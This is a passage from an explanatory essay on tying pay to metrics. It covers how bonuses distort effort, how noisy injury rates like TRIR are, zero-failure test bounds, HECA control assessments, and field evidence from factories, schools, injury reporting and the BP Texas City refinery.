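Past records also leave out actions that nobody had a reason to take. Suppose the team can log trivial faults as hazards. This third task has no value, so f = (1, 3, 0), but it raises the equal count as much as real work does, so g = (1, 1, 1). Nobody did it before the bonus, so the company reasonably saw g as (1, 1) and set the bonus at 2. The team now puts 2 units of effort into each of the three tasks. The count is 50 percent higher than the company expected, but the value is no higher, and the wasted effort halves the surplus from 4 to 2. If the company knew about the third task, it would cut the bonus to 1.33, but the surplus would still be only 53 percent of the maximum, instead of 80 percent.

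Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that designers build standardised tests to measure individual students reliably when little depends on the result, and that the features that make the tests reliable also make it worthwhile for teachers to coach students in test-taking. A test can therefore be informative until a school uses it to reward teachers. A fixed test suite has the same weakness, because keeping the prompts constant makes scores comparable from month to month but also makes the prompts easy to train on.

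*A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) estimates the correlation between a metric and the organisation's true goal before and after the metric is tied to rewards, and treats a fall as a sign of gaming. Data from a public-sector organisation fitted that pattern. The test requires some record of the true goal, even if it arrives too late or is too incomplete to base pay on. It can also miss gaming that began before the bonus was introduced, for instance where promotions already depended on the metric.

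### When a second metric helps

The equal count produces 2 units of effort on each kind of hazard, while the company wants 1 on minor hazards and 3 on severe ones, so the gap is (−1, +1). Another metric reduces distortion if it can move effort in that direction. The test is to multiply each entry of the gap by how much that task moves the new metric, then add the results. For a separate count of severe hazards, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the company should tie some pay to it. A second count of all hazards gives zero, so it can't correct the mix of work, though it would help average out noise.

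If the contract includes both counts, the company can pay 1 for every hazard and another 2 for each severe one, which produces the ideal effort of 1 and 3. Feltham and Xie (1994), in *The Accounting Review*, worked out the best weights for any number of metrics. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, uses their result to show that a contract can lead a risk-neutral agent to the ideal effort whenever there are as many independent metrics as tasks. Budde thinks it is more realistic to expect fewer metrics than tasks.

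The best weight on a metric can be negative. If the company counts all hazards fixed and minor hazards fixed, but doesn't count severe ones separately, it should pay 3 for every hazard and deduct 2 for each minor one. The team still earns 1 for fixing a minor hazard, so it has a reason to fix it, but it also has a reason to record it as severe, which would earn 3.

Such relabelling is a problem under either contract. Suppose that, under the contract with a separate severe-hazard count, each unit of effort spent on relabelling raises that count by 1. If the company doesn't expect relabelling and pays 1 for every hazard and a further 2 for each severe one, the team puts 1 unit of effort into minor hazards, 3 into severe ones and 2 into relabelling. The contract then achieves 60 percent, less than the 80 percent from the equal count alone. If the company does expect relabelling, the best bonuses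 are 1.67 for every hazard and a further 0.67 for each severe one, and the contract achieves 87 percent.

Noise has the same effect in this model. If the severe-hazard count is noisy, with rσ² = 1, but nobody relabels anything, the best bonuses are again 1.67 and 0.67, and a company that ignores the noise again ends up with 60 percent. In theory, then, an additional metric never does harm if the company gives it the right weight, however noisy or easy to game it is. The danger is that the company will overestimate the metric's quality, which seems more likely with gaming than with noise, because noise is visible in old records and gaming may begin only after the bonus does.

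Budde offers a test for weak points in a set of metrics. He calls the set balanced if every action that changes one metric also changes either another metric or the goal itself. Relabelling makes the set unbalanced because it raises the severe-hazard count and affects nothing else. The company could restore balance by having someone re-inspect the hazards and deducting 2 for each false label. With a risk-neutral agent, a balanced set can produce the ideal effort. This no longer holds if the contract must leave out a metric the set needs, for instance because a court couldn't verify it.

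Programme designers can also get into the habit of adding metrics. The National Research Council describes a US job-training programme that began in 1982 by rewarding local centres for placing people in jobs and for the starting wages those people earned. The centres concentrated on people with stronger work histories, who were easier to place. The programme added metrics to correct this, and its successor used 17.

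### Estimating f and g

A company can't observe either arrow directly, but it can estimate both well enough to reject a bad metric.

1. List the actions that would raise the metric, including worthless ones. The people who do the work know most of these, and Gibbons and Kaplan argue that metrics which managers develop themselves can work better than ostensibly perfect ones from outside. But a team may keep a profitable trick to itself, so the company should also ask an outsider to spend a few days trying to raise the metric without making anything safer.

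2. Put the actions into comparable units of effort. An hour is a reasonable start if the hours are about equally tiring. If the cost of one task rises c times as fast as the others, divide its entries in both f and g by the square root of c. In the example with C₂₂ = 9, this turns f from (1, 3) into (1, 1) and gives the correct share of 50 percent for the minor-hazard count.

3. Estimate f by asking several experts, separately, how many units of minor-hazard work they would give up for one unit of severe-hazard work. The angle depends only on such ratios, although the size of the bonus also depends on what the work is worth in money. Incident records can inform the value of minor-hazard work, but severe incidents are usually too rare for records to settle the ratio. Experts may also disagree because they want different things, in which case management has to decide what the goal is.

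4. Estimate g from occasions when effort on one task changed for reasons unrelated to the metric. If a new inspector spent 100 hours on severe hazards and the count rose by 20 more than it did at similar sites, that entry of g is about 0.2 per hour. A plain comparison of good and bad teams won't do, because good teams tend to do more of everything. For worthless actions there will be no records, so use the outsider's results.

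5. Calculate cos²θ over the whole range of plausible answers. Suppose the experts put the value of severe-hazard work anywhere from 1 to 5 times that of minor-hazard work. The minor-hazard count then achieves between 50 and 4 percent, and the equal count between 100 and 69 percent, so the company can reject the minor-hazard count without settling the argument. The severe-hazard count ranges from 50 to 96 percent and overtakes the equal count at a ratio of about 2.4. Choosing between those two requires a better estimate, as well as a comparison of their noise.

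6. Keep a separate record of the goal that doesn't affect anyone's pay, and check it against the metric after the bonus starts. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* describes a 1991 study that did this in a large urban school system, where random samples of students took independent tests to see whether they could match their scores on the familiar one. The safety team's equivalent would be a fresh set of prompts, or a re-inspection of randomly chosen sites. If the metric keeps improving and the separate record doesn't, the company's estimate of g is out of date, and it should lower the bonus while it finds out which action it missed.

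## Checking whether a safety metric can tell good work from luck

Even a metric that encourages the right goal is a poor basis for pay if luck affects it more than effort does. A company can calculate how much luck affects injury counts before it signs a contract. The usual measure is the total recordable injury rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Any case that needs more than first aid is recordable, so a cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death.

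### How precise an injury rate is

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction companies. In their parametric analysis, they assumed a probability distribution for injuries and calculated how precise a rate could be. They also used the companies' records in a non-parametric analysis to test whether past rates predicted later ones.

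They put the dataset at 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years. The original version, released under the same title by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), gives 17 years on its page of key takeaways. "Trillion" is probably a mistake for "billion", since 3.26 trillion hours would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each company. The same research group's *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.43 billion hours for 29 companies over seven years. The precision results don't depend on the dataset, because they come from a formula.

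The formula treats every hour of work as a separate trial and makes three assumptions: an hour either produces an injury or doesn't, the chance of injury is the same in every hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect another. Since the chance is tiny and the hours are many, the number of injuries then follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly N injuries is:

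P(N) = λᴺe^(−λ) / N!

A site that averages one injury a year has a 37 percent chance of none in a given year, a 37 percent chance of one, an 18 percent chance of two and an 8 percent chance of more, with the same workers taking the same care.

The assumption of a constant chance matters less than it seems, because the count of many rare, independent events is close to Poisson even when some hours are more dangerous than others. A bigger problem is that the mix of work can change between years, which changes the rate for reasons unrelated to care. When one accident injures several people, the injuries are clustered rather than independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

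From an observed count of k injuries, the 95 percent confidence interval that Hallowell and colleagues use for the expected number is very nearly:

k + 1.92 ± 1.96√(k + 0.96)

A method with 95 percent confidence produces intervals that contain the true value 95 percent of the time. One injury in 200,000 hours gives an interval from 0.18 to 5.66, so the site's true injury rate could be less than a fifth of its recorded rate or more than five times as high. If the site has two injuries the next year, the interval is 0.55 to 7.29, and the doubling is not evidence that anything has changed. These intervals are approximate. An exact calculation for one injury gives 0.03 to 5.57, which extends even lower.

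Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many hours of work. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company needs about 300 million hours, or a year's work from 150,000 people. Hallowell and colleagues also compare two hypothetical companies, one with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and one with 24 in 6 million (a rate of 0.8). The second company's rate is a little over half the first's, but if both had the same underlying risk, the first would still have at least 7 of the 31 injuries about 13 percent of the time.

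### What "almost entirely random" means

Hallowell and colleagues described TRIR as 96 to 98 percent random based on their non-parametric analysis. They fitted a statistical model to each company's history, and the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. They needed at least 100 months of data for reasonable predictions.

That percentage measures how often predictions fail, not the share of injuries that luck causes, and it can rise as a metric becomes more informative. Someone who knew a site's true risk could guess the exact number of injuries 37 percent of the time if the expected number was 1, but only 4 percent of the time if it was 100. The larger count is still a far better guide to the site's risk.

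The result also doesn't show that effort has no effect on injuries. If a company takes the same care every month, all the variation in its record is noise, and the record can't show what would happen if it took more. Comparisons between companies contain some signal. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, studied 31 utility and construction organisations in 2024 and found that those with lower injury rates over the previous 18 months had better protection against life-threatening hazards. Very large samples can help too. Oguz Erkal and colleagues pooled 2.87 billion hours from 27 companies and found that TRIR fell by 0.43, from an average of 1.00, at companies that adopted a hazard-recognition tool, relative to companies that had not. The companies chose whether to adopt it, so the tool may not have caused the whole fall.

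Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, but deaths are so rare that a real association would be hard to detect. The organisations that Bayona and colleagues studied had 4 deaths in 361 million hours. At that rate, 3.26 billion hours would include about 36 deaths, spread over 1,800 monthly company records. The finding still puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use TRIR as a proxy for fatal risk. If TRIR and deaths are unrelated, the metric is distorted as well as noisy.

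### A bonus for zero injuries

Suppose a company pays a team a bonus for every year without a recordable injury, and the team expects one injury a year at its usual level of care. The chance of a clean year is e^(−1), so the team gets the bonus 37 percent of the time without changing anything. If it halves its risk, the chance rises to e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, so it still misses the bonus in 39 percent of years. If half of all teams halve their risk and the others change nothing, 38 percent of the bonuses go to teams that changed nothing.

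Halving the risk raises the chance of payment by only 24 percentage points. Suppose the extra care takes effort that the team values at $5,000. The bonus must then be about $21,000 to make that care worthwhile, even if the team is indifferent to risk. A single injury would change the team's pay by $21,000, and a team that dislikes risk will want a higher salary to accept this. If the company instead offers a $5,000 bonus to match the effort, halving the risk gains the team only about $1,200 on average, which is too little to justify the effort financially.

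The bonus also stops motivating anyone to be careful after the first injury. At the usual risk, the team has a 39 percent chance of an injury in the first half of the year. If that happens, being careful for the rest of the year can't earn the team the bonus, but it can still get the bonus by not reporting the injury.

A longer period or a larger team doesn't rescue a bonus for zero injuries:

| Expected injuries at usual risk | Chance of bonus at usual risk | Chance after halving the risk | Gain in percentage points |
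|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 24 |
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 23 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 8 |

If the chance of a clean record is u after the risk is halved, it is u² at the usual risk, because twice as many injuries are expected. Halving the risk therefore raises the chance of a clean record by u − u², which is at most 25 percentage points. The gain is small when expected injuries are so few that nearly everyone gets the bonus, or so many that nearly nobody does.

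A rule that allows some injuries makes better use of a long record. If the company expects 20 injuries and pays when there are 14 or fewer, it will pay about 10 percent of the time if the risk is at its usual level and 92 percent of the time if the risk has halved. At a TRIR of 1.0, a company would expect 20 injuries in 4 million hours of work. That is a small fraction of the 300 million hours in the precision calculation, because detecting a halving is much easier than measuring the risk to within 5 percent. To detect a 10 percent reduction with similar reliability, the company would need about 620 expected injuries, or roughly 125 million hours.

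Even 4 million hours is 40 years of work for a team of 50. A company could accumulate that many hours in one year by pooling 2,000 employees. Pooling makes the metric a more reliable measure of the whole company, but it weakens each team's incentive because each team has little influence on the result. If one team of 100 halves its risk and the other 19 teams change nothing, the chance of the bonus rises by about 2 percentage points.

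A company considering an injury bonus should first estimate how many injuries to expect at its usual risk, choose the improvement it wants to reward, and calculate the chance of paying the bonus with and without that improvement. If the two chances are close, it needs another metric or a fixed salary.

### Tests with no observed failures

The safety team with the test suite has the same problem when its product passes every test. Suppose the product fails on a share p of all requests, and the team runs n independent tests drawn at random from those requests. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time:

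(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about **3/n**.

A clean run of 1,000 tests rules out failure rates above about 0.3 percent. If customers send a million requests a day, that bound still allows 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need 3 million clean tests. The same rule works for injuries. A million hours is five units of 200,000, so a record with no injuries gives an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 injuries per 200,000 hours. Hallowell and colleagues give 0.77 for this case, mainly because they calculate a two-sided interval.

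A bonus for a clean run of 1,000 tests works just like the bonus for an injury-free year. If the product fails once in 1,000 requests, the company pays the bonus 37 percent of the time, and if the team halves the failure rate, it pays 61 percent of the time. But the company can usually run more tests, whereas it has to wait for injury data. With 20,000 tests and a limit of 14 failures, it would pay 10 percent of the time at the original failure rate and 92 percent of the time at the halved rate.

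The bound holds only if the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of one prompt may amount to little more than one test, and a second run of the same suite mostly repeats the first. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the sample. If the team chose the prompts itself, or trained the model on them, 3/n does not bound the failure rate customers will see.

### Measuring controls instead of injuries

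One way to measure safety when injuries are few is to record whether protection is in place. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposed such a metric, called HECA. An observer visits a crew at work, lists the hazards with enough physical energy that contact would most likely cause a serious injury or death, and checks whether each has a direct control. The score is the percentage that do.

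A direct control must target the hazard, bring the energy below the dangerous level when workers install and use it properly, and still work if someone makes a mistake during the job. A fall-arrest harness can qualify, but training and warning signs don't. In Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls, including a switched-off power line, and four don't, including the suspended load. The score is 5/9, or 56 percent.

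Every visit produces data whether or not anyone gets hurt, so HECA is much less noisy than TRIR. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a company making 100 safety observations a month could assess more than 1,000 hazards a year. About 160 independent hazards are enough to distinguish a score of 60 percent from one of 50 percent with the same reliability as the 14-injury rule. Hazards on one site share a crew and a supervisor, so they are not fully independent, and the company would need more than 160.

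A precise score is useful only if it is related to harm. Bayona and colleagues were the first to test this, by comparing HECA scores with injuries over the following four months. Each additional percentage point was associated with 3 percent fewer serious injuries and deaths, so a score 10 points higher would be associated with about 26 percent fewer. This is encouraging but preliminary, because the companies had volunteered, the study can't establish cause, and the 31 organisations had only 106 serious injuries and deaths in 22 months, which suggests about 19 in the four months after scoring. But higher HECA scores were also associated with more injuries that led to restricted work or a job transfer, and better safety briefings were associated with more serious injuries, perhaps because companies with good briefings report more of them.

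HECA scores depend heavily on the observer. In 55 comparisons, the scores given by a company's assessor and a researcher watching the same task had a correlation of 0.68. A hazard that the observer overlooks is left out of the calculation, which can raise the score. If the observer in the crane example had missed two of the uncontrolled hazards, the crew would have scored 5/7, or 71 percent. The definition of a hazard also varies. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell set the threshold at 1,500 joules, but Edison Electric Institute's *The HECA Rulebook* (2023) uses 500 foot-pounds (about 680 joules), so two companies can get different scores for identical work.

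HECA covers only observed work, so it can miss a fault inside equipment or a dangerous job on the night shift. It also leaves out low-energy hazards such as repetitive strain, and it gives every high-energy hazard the same weight, no matter how many people are at risk.

Oguz Erkal and Hallowell recommend using HECA for learning rather than for comparing teams, because they expect that rewarding any metric can encourage misreporting. Some companies do the assessments but deliberately don't use the score, so that targets don't distort the data. Bayona and colleagues' assessors were collecting data for research, but a supervisor whose bonus depends on the score would have a reason to visit the best-protected crews or list fewer hazards. A company that wants to base pay on HECA scores should at least choose sites and times at random and send observers whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

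## Evidence on how people respond to metric-based pay

In theory, people paid on a metric do more of the measured task and, if the tasks compete for their effort, less of the unmeasured one. Whether they do less of the unmeasured task is hard to check, because an employer with good records of that task could have based pay on it too. Researchers have to record it themselves, preferably without telling the workers, who might take more care if they knew.

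### Factory workers paid for quantity

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports on a study of 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did light jobs such as packing clocks and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but knew little about its quality, because they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and didn't trace faulty items to the workers who made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

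The experiment had nine sessions, typically three days long. After a period of normal work, half of the workers, picked at random, received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The target was on average 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay. Nobody told the workers they were in an experiment.

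Output was 25.6 percent above its normal level with the bonus and 9.4 percent above it with the encouraging letter, so the money itself added about 16 percentage points. Quality fell, with the defect rate (the share of possible mistakes that workers made) averaging 0.9 percent at first, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus.

When Hong and colleagues compared each worker with herself, they estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 percent relative to the letter. That number is hard to interpret because it comes from a regression on logarithms, and a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every record, which makes one defect instead of none look like an enormous proportional increase. They report that changing the constant or using the plain defect rate doesn't alter their conclusion,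 but the rise from 1.2 to 1.6 percent gives a better idea of the scale.

Output net of defects still rose. Whether the factories gained depends on the cost of a defect, which corresponds to B₂ in the earlier formula. Suppose workers have one chance to make a mistake on each unit. Workers who made 100 units with 1.2 defects now make about 116 with 1.86. The factory gets 16 more units and 0.66 more defects, so it is better off, before paying the bonus, unless a defect costs as much as about 24 good units are worth. A crooked label on a clock box costs far less than that, but a missed crack in a pressure vessel could cost far more.

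Nearly all of the change came from workers whose usual pay was a fixed hourly wage:

| Usual pay | Output with the letter | Output with the bonus | Defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +21% | +50% | +97% |
| Piece rate | +1% | +5% | no significant change |

This difference doesn't arise in the earlier numerical example, where C₁₁ and C₂₂ were constant, so an extra bonus displaced the same amount of unmeasured work whatever the agent already earned per unit. Hong and colleagues get the difference by assuming that C₁₁ rises with effort, so people who already work fast find it harder to speed up. Workers on piece rates were probably close to their limit before the experiment started.

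In the same model, a higher piece rate leads workers to put less effort into quality, so those workers may have cut back long before the inspectors arrived. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that piece rates protect quality. A company could make the same mistake if it added a second safety bonus, saw no further harm and decided that bonuses are harmless. The comparison between the two groups is also weaker than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the letters but not the factories' pay systems, and the tasks differed between sessions.

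Among workers on a fixed wage, the encouraging letter raised output about two-fifths as much as the bonus did, at almost no cost. Comparing each worker with herself showed no accompanying rise in defects, although the raw average did go up. Holmström suggested that modest bonuses work partly by showing employees what management wants, and a letter can do that too. The letter's effect lasted through the whole round, but a round was typically only one day, and later letters might achieve much less than the first.

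### Teachers paid for exam results

In Fujian the two kinds of effort competed within the same hour. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a longer programme in which they competed less. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, which it had picked at random from a group of 100. Teachers won prizes if their school's average score on the government's district exams was high or improving. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary.

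Scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the programme schools by the second year, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 59th. Most of that gain had little to do with learning. To stop teachers from encouraging weak pupils to drop out, the charity counted an absent pupil as 15 marks out of 100 in six subjects and zero in English, an average of 12.9. If p is the share of pupils who sat the exam and T is their average mark, a school's score was:

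pT + 12.9(1 − p)

In the second year, about 59% of pupils sat the exam, and they scored about 38 marks on average. Pupils who didn't sit it were counted as scoring 12.9. The programme raised participation by 7 percentage points, which added 0.07 × (38 − 12.9), or 1.8 marks, to the overall average. It also raised the marks of those who sat the exam by 1.7, which added 0.59 × 1.7, or 1.0 mark. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from more pupils sitting the exam.

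The dropout rate, which the rule was meant to reduce, didn't change. Keeping a struggling child in school all year raised the score, but so did persuading an enrolled child to sit a $2 exam, which is much easier. Anyone who adds a clause to a contract to close a loophole should look for the easiest way to satisfy the new clause.

The charity also gave its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. In the second year, pupils in the programme schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the government exams but no higher on the charity's. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But other results fit the same pattern. The pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, and the gain on the formula used to award prizes disappeared the year after the prizes ended.

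The teachers' behaviour fits these results. Headmasters in programme schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report exam-preparation sessions, but teachers were still absent about 20 percent of the time. Homework didn't change either, although three-quarters of the teachers told researchers that they had set more. The researchers could detect this discrepancy only because they had also asked the pupils, a check that most of the evidence on safety pay lacks.

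The programme therefore added narrow work without measurably reducing the broader kind. One likely reason is that Kenyan teachers hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so the sessions didn't have to displace lessons. In the model's terms, C₁₂ was close to zero. The prizes produced some benefit, but much less than the formula indicated.

Other school programmes have had worse side effects. Glewwe and colleagues cite work by Koretz on Kentucky, where scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards but by much less on a different test. They also cite Figlio and Winicki, who found that Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on the days of high-stakes tests.

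### Unrewarded work that held up

Several field studies found that paying for one task did not visibly harm work on the others. Hong and colleagues think the main difference is whether the employer can observe the unrewarded work. The closest comparison comes from one of the factories they studied, where Hossain and List (2012) tested a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe. They found no evidence that workers gave up quality to earn the bonus.

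Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment at an economics journal, where Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees to send in their reports before a deadline. The reports came faster, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. The referees cut back only on their anonymous reports to the papers' authors, which became slightly shorter. Lazear's study of windscreen fitters on piece rates is a weaker test of whether such pay diverts effort from quality, because the fitters were already penalised for poor work by having to replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost.

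When an employer can see work that the contract doesn't reward, workers still have an incentive to do it, because neglecting it risks their reputation and perhaps their next promotion. This protects safety work only partly. The search for unknown failures is more like packing clocks in Fujian than fitting windscreens, because a supervisor can see that a team spent two days looking for hazards but can't easily tell how hard it looked, and a hazard the team missed may stay hidden for years.

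Visibility doesn't explain every favourable result. In an Indian experiment by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, paying teachers for test scores also improved pupils' results in subjects that earned the teachers nothing, and on unfamiliar questions that tested conceptual understanding. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for this when work on one task helps with another. Glewwe and colleagues suggest two explanations for the contrast with Kenya. Teachers may think a strong individual reward is worth the effort of real teaching, but respond to a modest prize shared by the whole school only with tricks that take little effort. Alternatively, the Indian pupils may have learned exam technique that also worked in the other subjects and on the unfamiliar questions. When Glewwe and colleagues wrote, the Indian programme had not ended, so nobody yet knew whether the gains would last.

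### How companies pay for safety

There is much less research on safety pay, although such pay is common. The GAO surveyed a representative sample of US manufacturing sites and estimated that 25 percent had a safety incentive scheme in 2010. About 22 percent had rate-based schemes, which reward workers for low numbers of reported injuries, and 14 percent had behaviour-based schemes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. Some had both. About 12 percent of sites with fewer than 50 workers had rate-based schemes, compared with 45 percent of sites with 250 or more. Nearly three-quarters of the sites with rate-based schemes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries at all, the kind of bonus that depends most on luck.

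Pressure from customers may be one reason for these schemes. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 percent of those whose clients had asked to see their injury rates had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13 percent of the others. The samples were small.

More recently, Oguz Erkal and colleagues surveyed 72 member companies of the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a research group at the University of Colorado. Twenty-four of the companies (33 percent) tied pay to safety metrics, and 21 of those 24 (88 percent) used TRIR. Half of the 24 also used the rate of injuries that led to days off, restricted work or a job transfer. The 21 companies used TRIR even though the alliance had already published its finding that TRIR is almost entirely random. Because of that finding, the alliance's members presumably include more sceptics than the industry as a whole.

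Their reasons were mostly practical. Injury rates are easy to collect, clients ask for them, and companies can compare theirs with national figures. Respondents also thought the bonuses showed employees that injuries mattered, drew more people into safety discussions and directed money to prevention. Several companies had invested heavily in preventing injuries, for example by employing athletic trainers to reduce muscle strains. This investment benefits the people who would have been hurt, and it is also what the theory of distortion would predict, since strains add to TRIR but very rarely kill anyone.

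The same companies described serious drawbacks. Leaders overreacted to minor injuries, which one respondent compared to "sending in the cavalry when medical treatment occurs". Workers became reluctant to report injuries and near misses, and managers tried to get cases classified as too minor to record. One respondent noted that a company can have a good TRIR without effective controls on its most dangerous tasks. Five of the 24 companies saw no advantage in paying for safety metrics, and two saw no drawback. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

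Most of the money went to senior managers, executives and middle managers. Only four of the 24 companies paid incentives throughout the company, and those typically left out union workers. The people who get hurt and decide whether to report it therefore mostly don't earn the bonus, which complicates any study of how bonuses affect reporting.

### Whether injury bonuses discourage reporting

The GAO reported that two studies found no link between incentive schemes and injury reporting, but only one of them examined bonuses tied to injury rates. That study surveyed nurses in two states about how often injuries were reported at their workplaces, and their impressions may have been wrong. The other study examined only behaviour-based schemes, which give workers no direct reason to hide an injury.

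Three other studies that the GAO reviewed found fewer injuries where companies had incentive schemes. Only one separated the two types, and it found that behaviour-based schemes reduced injury rates while rate-based ones had no effect. None of the three measured how much of the reduction came from injuries going unreported. Researchers seldom have access to workers' medical records, so they usually cannot count unreported injuries.

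Several of the more than 50 experts and officials the GAO interviewed thought that rate-based schemes discourage injury reporting. They expected the problem to be worst when the injury is easy to hide, the reward is large, or a whole team loses its reward because of one person's injury. These predictions are reasonable given the incentives, but they are not measurements.

Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) anonymously surveyed 1,020 apprentices through three union training programmes for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, 58 percent of the apprentices worked where there was a reward for avoiding injury or a penalty for being injured. The researchers found no relationship between rewards and reporting, but reporting was 50 percent less frequent where employers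 disciplined workers for injuries.

Under-reporting was widespread, whatever the cause. Fewer than half of the apprentices (46.4 percent) said workers reported injuries most of the time. ISHN's *If you get hurt and report it you will be replaced* reports that about a third said injuries on their sites were rarely or never reported. Nearly one in six knew of a colleague who had used private health insurance for a work injury instead of claiming compensation.

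The carpenter study seems to suggest that a company should worry more about punishment than about bonuses, but the two may be connected. If a site manager's bonus depends on TRIR, an apprentice is unlikely to know about the bonus but quite likely to notice how the manager treats people who get hurt. He would then tell a researcher about the discipline and not the incentive behind it. Nobody has tested this explanation with the carpenters' answers, and the survey can't show whether discipline or underreporting came first at any site.

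ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 27 percent of whom admitted that they had at some point failed to report an injury at work. Fear of losing a safety incentive was one of the reasons, but 72 percent of those who had not reported an injury agreed that it had been too small to report.

Removing a bonus may do little to improve injury reporting if workers have other reasons not to report. The GAO estimated that almost 70 percent of manufacturers had systems for disciplining unsafe behaviour and that 56 percent tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident. It cites a study of a large retail chain by Morantz and Mas, who found signs that such testing discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries.

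### What the bonuses at Texas City paid for

An injury bonus can also draw attention away from rare disasters, a danger that studies of reporting don't address. The usual example is the BP refinery at Texas City, but its pay plan makes the case more complicated than most retellings suggest. According to the CSB's investigation report, cost categories determined 50 percent of the site's bonus and safety determined 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety metric was the recordable injury rate. As the CSB describes it, that rate excluded deaths, which TRIR usually counts.

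Senior managers had separate performance contracts that affected their pay. These did count deaths, days lost, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, but they didn't include process safety. Health, safety and the environment together usually made up less than 20 percent of the weighting, while costs and financial results made up the largest share.

Specialists at BP's Texas City refinery tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of safety actions, but BP left these figures out of the bonus plan and the performance contracts. BP could measure part of process safety and chose to pay for something else, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the neglected task goes unpaid because nobody can measure it.

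This also makes the studies in which visible work held up without a reward less reassuring. Referees protect their reputations with an editor who reads what they write and cares about it. Visibility helps much less when the people who set the pay can see a problem and don't act on it. BP's executives in London had seen a 2002 study that warned of a possible major incident at the refinery, after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. The same study described the refinery's personal safety performance as excellent.

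The explosion is hard to blame on the injury bonus in particular. The refinery had cut its maintenance spending by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, and much of that happened before BP took over the site in its merger with Amoco. If pay contributed, the half of the bonus that depended on costs is more likely to have done so than the tenth that depended on injuries, because spending less on maintenance is one of the quickest ways to reduce costs. A company that examines only the safety part of its bonus plan would overlook the rewards for cost and output, which also reward measured tasks and may compete with prevention more directly than a safety metric does.

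The injury rate seems to have done harm mainly because its improvement reassured BP's executives, which could have happened even if it had affected nobody's pay. Refinery staff also recorded 48,000 safety observations in 2004 as part of a programme, but these didn't typically cover process safety either. With only one refinery and no comparison site, there is no way to estimate how much a different bonus plan would have changed.

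### Injury rates after companies stopped relying on them

If injury metrics suppress reports, recorded injuries should rise when a company relies less on those metrics. Oguz Erkal and colleagues looked for this rise in the monthly records of 29 companies from 2018 to 2024. Thirteen of the companies had accepted the alliance's criticism of TRIR and considered alternative metrics. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, the researchers took the change in TRIR at those 13 companies and subtracted the change over the same period at companies that had not taken this step. This removes trends that affected all the companies, such as a change in the economy.

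TRIR rose by 0.35 at the 13 companies relative to the others, from an average of 1.16, an increase of about 30 percent. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, and the gap widened with time. At the original rate, 2.43 billion hours of work would include about 14,000 injuries, so luck in individual accidents is unlikely to explain the rise. But with only 13 companies in the group, a few taking on more dangerous work could still have affected the result.

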